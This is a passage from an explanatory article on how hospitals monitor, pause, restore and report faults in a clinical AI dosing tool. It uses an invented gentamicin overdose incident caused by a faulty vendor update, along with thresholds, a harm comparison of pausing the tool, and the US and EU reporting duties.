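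In the case of a gentamicin overdose, the clinical owner could explain how doctors on the ward check kidney results, and the model owner could find out which result the tool had read. The clinical reviewer records the incident's details, severity, root cause and potential for harm, even if nobody was harmed. The two owners then carry out the corrective measures. Nicoleta Economou, who directs Duke's AI evaluation and governance programme, said at the event covered by Healthcare Innovation that reviewers work with the people accountable for a tool but reach their own conclusions. This independence matters because a tool's owners usually want to keep it running.

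Duke collects other concerns about AI, such as poor usability, unfairness or a bad fit with the workflow, in a separate central repository. A doctor might complain, for example, that the tool's window covers the drug chart. One such complaint would rarely justify a pause, but 30 could explain why doctors accept suggestions without looking at the chart. Keeping these complaints separate also prevents safety reports from getting lost among them.

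Reviewers escalate severe events to AI governance leaders when necessary. Dashboards track issues and safety events by tool, location and severity, and Duke normalises the counts to make them comparable. For instance, ten reports from the example tool's 6,000 monthly suggestions is a much lower rate than three reports from a tool that staff used 100 times.

The flag's main weakness is that it depends on somebody knowing that AI was involved. MedStar has a similar mechanism, and Ratwani calls it "a weak solution" because staff may blame something else. A hospital could compensate by automatically comparing every safety report with its AI tools' logs and flagging any patient for whom a tool made a suggestion in the previous two days. Many matches would be coincidences, but a reviewer could dismiss most of them quickly. In remarks published in March 2026, Economou said Duke was still introducing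 its flag, so it is too early to judge the system by its results.

### Thresholds for action

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) warns that checks on AI tools in use are often manual and sporadic, so a tool may do significant harm before clinicians detect a decline in its performance. Gaube and colleagues suggest also monitoring clusters of overrides, IT tickets, processing times and near misses, and doing extra reviews after incidents, sudden changes in performance and software updates.

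A signal is useful only if the hospital has already decided how to respond to it. The table gives invented thresholds for the example tool.

| Signal | Threshold | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong facts on the screen | A kidney, allergy or weight entry that contradicts the record, for two patients in one day | Pause at once |
| Version number | Any change that the committee hasn't released | Pause until someone explains it |
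| Kidney results that the tool reads | No patient with poor kidney function in 50 suggestions in a row | Check the data feed within an hour |
| Overrides | A ward's weekly rate doubles | Expert review within two days |
| Monthly random sample | 9 or more unsafe suggestions out of 100 | Committee review within a week |

The first threshold covers wrong facts rather than unsafe suggestions because the committee already knows that the tool makes about 8 unsafe suggestions a day. A rule that paused the tool after any unsafe suggestion would stop it every day. A screen that contradicts the patient's record, however, suggests that something has changed.

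The kidney threshold can detect a fault before anyone recognises an unsafe suggestion. In the invented silent run, one patient in ten had poor kidney function, so the chance of 50 suggestions in a row including no such patient is about 0.5% (0.9⁵⁰). If the software checks four batches of 50 a day, it will raise a false alarm about once every seven weeks. Staff can tolerate that if checking each alarm takes a few minutes.

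### Who may pause a tool at once

Any clinician can ignore the tool's advice for their own patient. A named person on duty at every hour should be able to stop the tool throughout the hospital, such as the senior pharmacist by day and the senior physician on call at night. That person should be able to act on a credible report of serious risk, without the sponsor's consent or proof of the cause. They should tell the committee's chair straight away, but the chair shouldn't be able to restart the tool alone.

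The hospital has to decide who can pause a tool before anything goes wrong, because the committee may meet only once a month and people disagree about early evidence. The sponsor may think two similar errors are a coincidence, the vendor may say that no other customer has complained, and a junior doctor may fear blame for stopping a popular tool. If the charter already names the person who decides, that person can act at any hour without first persuading the others. The hospital should also promise not to penalise anyone who, in good faith, pauses a tool that turns out to be sound.

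Joyce and colleagues recommend planning for emergency pauses and preparing a substitute workflow, but in their outline of Duke's system they don't name anyone who can pause a tool immediately. Whoever is named also has to be able to switch the tool off. If the vendor hosts the software, the hospital may need its own way to block the connection, and the people on the rota should practise using it.

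### A faulty update, hour by hour

In this invented incident, the hospital's laboratory adds a comment to every test result that shows poor kidney function. The vendor's updated tool can't read a result with a comment, so it treats the result as missing and defaults to normal kidney function. The vendor missed the fault because it tested the update at hospitals whose laboratories don't add comments.

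| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 02:00 | The vendor installs the update. Its advance notice is in an IT mailbox that nobody has checked |
| 04:30 | The tool suggests a full dose of gentamicin for a man with failing kidneys. The screen describes his kidney function as normal, and the doctor accepts. No pharmacist is on duty, and he receives the dose |
| 09:40 | On another ward, a pharmacist stops a similar order and files a safety report with the AI flag |
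| 10:15 | A second pharmacist reports the same contradiction between the screen and the laboratory result |
| 10:25 | The senior pharmacist on duty pauses the tool. A notice tells doctors to use the written guideline and recheck every suggestion they accepted today |
| 10:50 | The technology owner finds the change of version in the log and phones the vendor |
| 11:45 | The technology owner reproduces the fault with test records |
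| 12:30 | Pharmacists start comparing the kidney values the tool used with those in the laboratory system |
| 13:15 | They find the man from 04:30. His doctor cancels the next dose, orders blood tests and tells him what happened |
| 16:00 | The vendor confirms the fault, warns its other customers and restores the old version on the hospital's test system |

The pharmacists have to search all suggestions since the update, including those that nobody reported. If suggestions arrive at an even rate, there are about 70, including 7 for patients with poor kidney function. Suppose 4 of the 7 were unsafe, and a doctor corrected one, the pharmacists stopped two, and the man received the fourth. A search for gentamicin alone could miss other drugs that need a lower dose when kidney function is poor.

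The kidney threshold would have raised an alarm at about 08:00, after 50 suggestions, earlier than the first report but too late to protect the man. Only the version threshold, which would have paused the tool at 02:00, could have done so. The monthly sample would have been a poor safeguard, because even with this fault it would reach the threshold of 9 only about half the time.

Any safeguard that relies on the tool's reading of kidney function would have failed too. For example, if the hospital sends suggestions for patients with poor kidney function to a pharmacist, the software that selects those suggestions should read the laboratory result directly.

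The man is entitled to a clear explanation even if his kidneys recover. *Adverse event reporting in healthcare* describes Canadian guidelines under which staff explain what happened, discuss the next steps of the investigation and offer support. Hospitals there can also reimburse some of the patient's expenses without admitting legal liability. The doctor should mention the software, because describing the event only as "a dosing error" would leave out part of the cause.

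### Whether a pause does less harm than continued use

Pausing a tool can also harm patients if it normally prevents errors. In the invented silent run, doctors working alone chose an unsafe drug or dose for 6% of patients, or 12 a day. Suppose 3 of those 12 patients had poor kidney function. With the faulty update, 12 of the tool's 20 daily suggestions for patients with poor kidney function are unsafe, and doctors accept half of the unsafe ones because the screen wrongly shows normal kidney function. The tool still works for everyone else. The table shows roughly how many unsafe orders there are a day before any pharmacist checks them.

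| Decision | Patients with poor kidney function | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep using the tool | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Pause it for everyone | 3 | 9 | 12 |
| Block it only for patients with poor kidney function | 3 | 3 | 6 |

A full pause leads to the most unsafe orders, because 180 patients a day lose a tool that still works for them. But in these totals, an overdose that destroys the kidneys counts the same as an unnecessarily long course of antibiotics. If an unsafe order for a patient with poor kidney function does *w* times as much harm as any other unsafe order, the daily harm is 6*w* + 3 with continued use and 3*w* + 9 with a full pause. The full pause does less harm if *w* is greater than 2, which seems likely for a drug that can cause permanent kidney damage.

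Blocking the tool only for the patients at risk is better than either. But at 10:25 nobody knew the fault affected only kidney results, and a wrong guess could have left other patients exposed. A full pause adds 6 unsafe orders a day compared with the narrower restriction, so a four-hour pause to find the cause would add about one, and a week-long pause would add 42. Whoever pauses a tool should therefore set a time, perhaps that afternoon, to decide whether a restriction would be enough.

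Waiting for the committee would have been much worse. If it met monthly, the next meeting would have been 15 days away on average, and by then doctors would have accepted about 90 unsafe orders for patients with poor kidney function.

These results depend on knowing how well doctors do without the tool. Doctors who have relied on it for a year may do worse than the 6% in the silent run. A hospital that has never measured a tool's benefit has little evidence that a pause would harm anyone, so it should be quicker to pause.

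### Return or withdrawal

The committee had already approved the old version, so the hospital only has to confirm that the vendor has restored it correctly. The technology owner can run the morning's 70 cases through it, plus 200 older kidney results with comments attached. If the tool reads all 200 correctly, its true misreading rate is probably below about 1.5% (3 ÷ 200). The committee's chair and a senior pharmacist who doesn't own the tool should then both agree to the restart. For the first two weeks, pharmacists could check every suggestion for patients with poor kidney function.

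A corrected version of the update would need its own tool release and a new risk grade. The investigation should also examine how people and the screen contributed. Gaube and colleagues list misleading interfaces, workload and insufficient training among the possible causes of a recurring problem. In this incident, the screen showed "normal" for a result the tool hadn't read, instead of a value with its date.

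The committee should withdraw a tool if the vendor can't explain a serious fault, if the fault returns after a repair, or if the vendor won't give notice of updates. It should also withdraw a tool if using it safely would take more staff time than its benefit justifies. After withdrawal, the hospital still needs the logs for later complaints, and doctors need an up-to-date guideline to replace the tool.

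### Reporting outside the hospital

Pausing the tool at one hospital does not protect patients elsewhere who are treated with the same version. The table lists the main ways to report a fault outside the hospital.

| Route | Who reports | What they report | Deadline or start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Hospital, under its contract | Any suspected fault | Ideally the same day |
| Patient safety organisation (US) | Hospital, voluntarily | Harm and near misses, in confidence | None |
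| ECRI's Problem Reporting Network | Health care staff and organisations, voluntarily | Suspected AI errors, including those caught in time | None |
| FDA device reporting | Hospital, by law | Deaths to FDA and the maker; serious injuries to the maker | 10 working days |
| EU device vigilance | Maker, by law; hospital where national law requires it | Serious incidents | For the maker, 15 days; 10 after a death or unexpected serious deterioration; 2 for a serious public health threat |
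| EU AI Act | Hospital, by law | Serious incidents, to the vendor first and then the authorities | Immediately, from 2 August 2028 for medical devices |

Reporting a fault to the vendor is usually quickest, because the vendor can correct the software for every customer. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* recommends contracts that specify who must notify whom of an incident and who can see the logs, though a contract can't override legal duties. Ratwani points out that suppliers of patient-record software typically have "hold-harmless" clauses, which leave the healthcare organisation responsible. He expects AI vendors to do the same, but would prefer shared responsibility.

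In the United States, reporting duties depend on whether the tool is a medical device and on what happened to the patient. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) explain in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* that makers, importers and "user facilities", which include hospitals, all have reporting duties. If the man in the invented incident suffered permanent kidney damage, the hospital would have to report it to the vendor. It would not have to report the two orders that the pharmacists stopped, but it could do so voluntarily. The vendor must report a malfunction if a recurrence would be likely to cause death or serious injury. It normally has 30 days, or 5 working days if urgent action is needed to prevent substantial harm to public health.

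If the tool isn't legally a device, these duties don't apply, but the hospital can still report problems voluntarily. The Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI favour voluntary reporting because it lets hospitals share lessons without revealing their identity. ECRI, which extended its network to AI errors in August 2026, investigates each report and tells the sender what it found.

In the EU, makers of medical devices must already report serious incidents and send customers a field safety notice when they take corrective action. The AI Act will also require hospitals to suspend a high-risk system if they have reason to think that using it as instructed presents a risk to health or safety. That requirement starts on the same date as the Act's reporting duty, but hospitals should give someone the power to pause a tool before then.

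Public databases are a poor place to check whether other hospitals have had trouble with a tool. Babic and colleagues found 943 reports to FDA about AI devices from 2010 to 2023, of which 594 involved two kinds of product, one that identifies microbes and one that measures blood glucose. None of the reports gave the location of the event, and about a third had no date. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* adds that device classifications lack codes specific to AI, and that the EU had not yet deployed the incident-reporting module of its shared device database.

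A lack of reports about a device isn't good evidence that it is safe. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices. Makers had recalled 43 of them by August 2024. For 22 of those, the researchers found no matching problem report in the FDA database and no field safety notice in the 18 European countries they searched. A hospital that suspects a fault should therefore ask the vendor whether other customers have reported it, and get the answer in writing.
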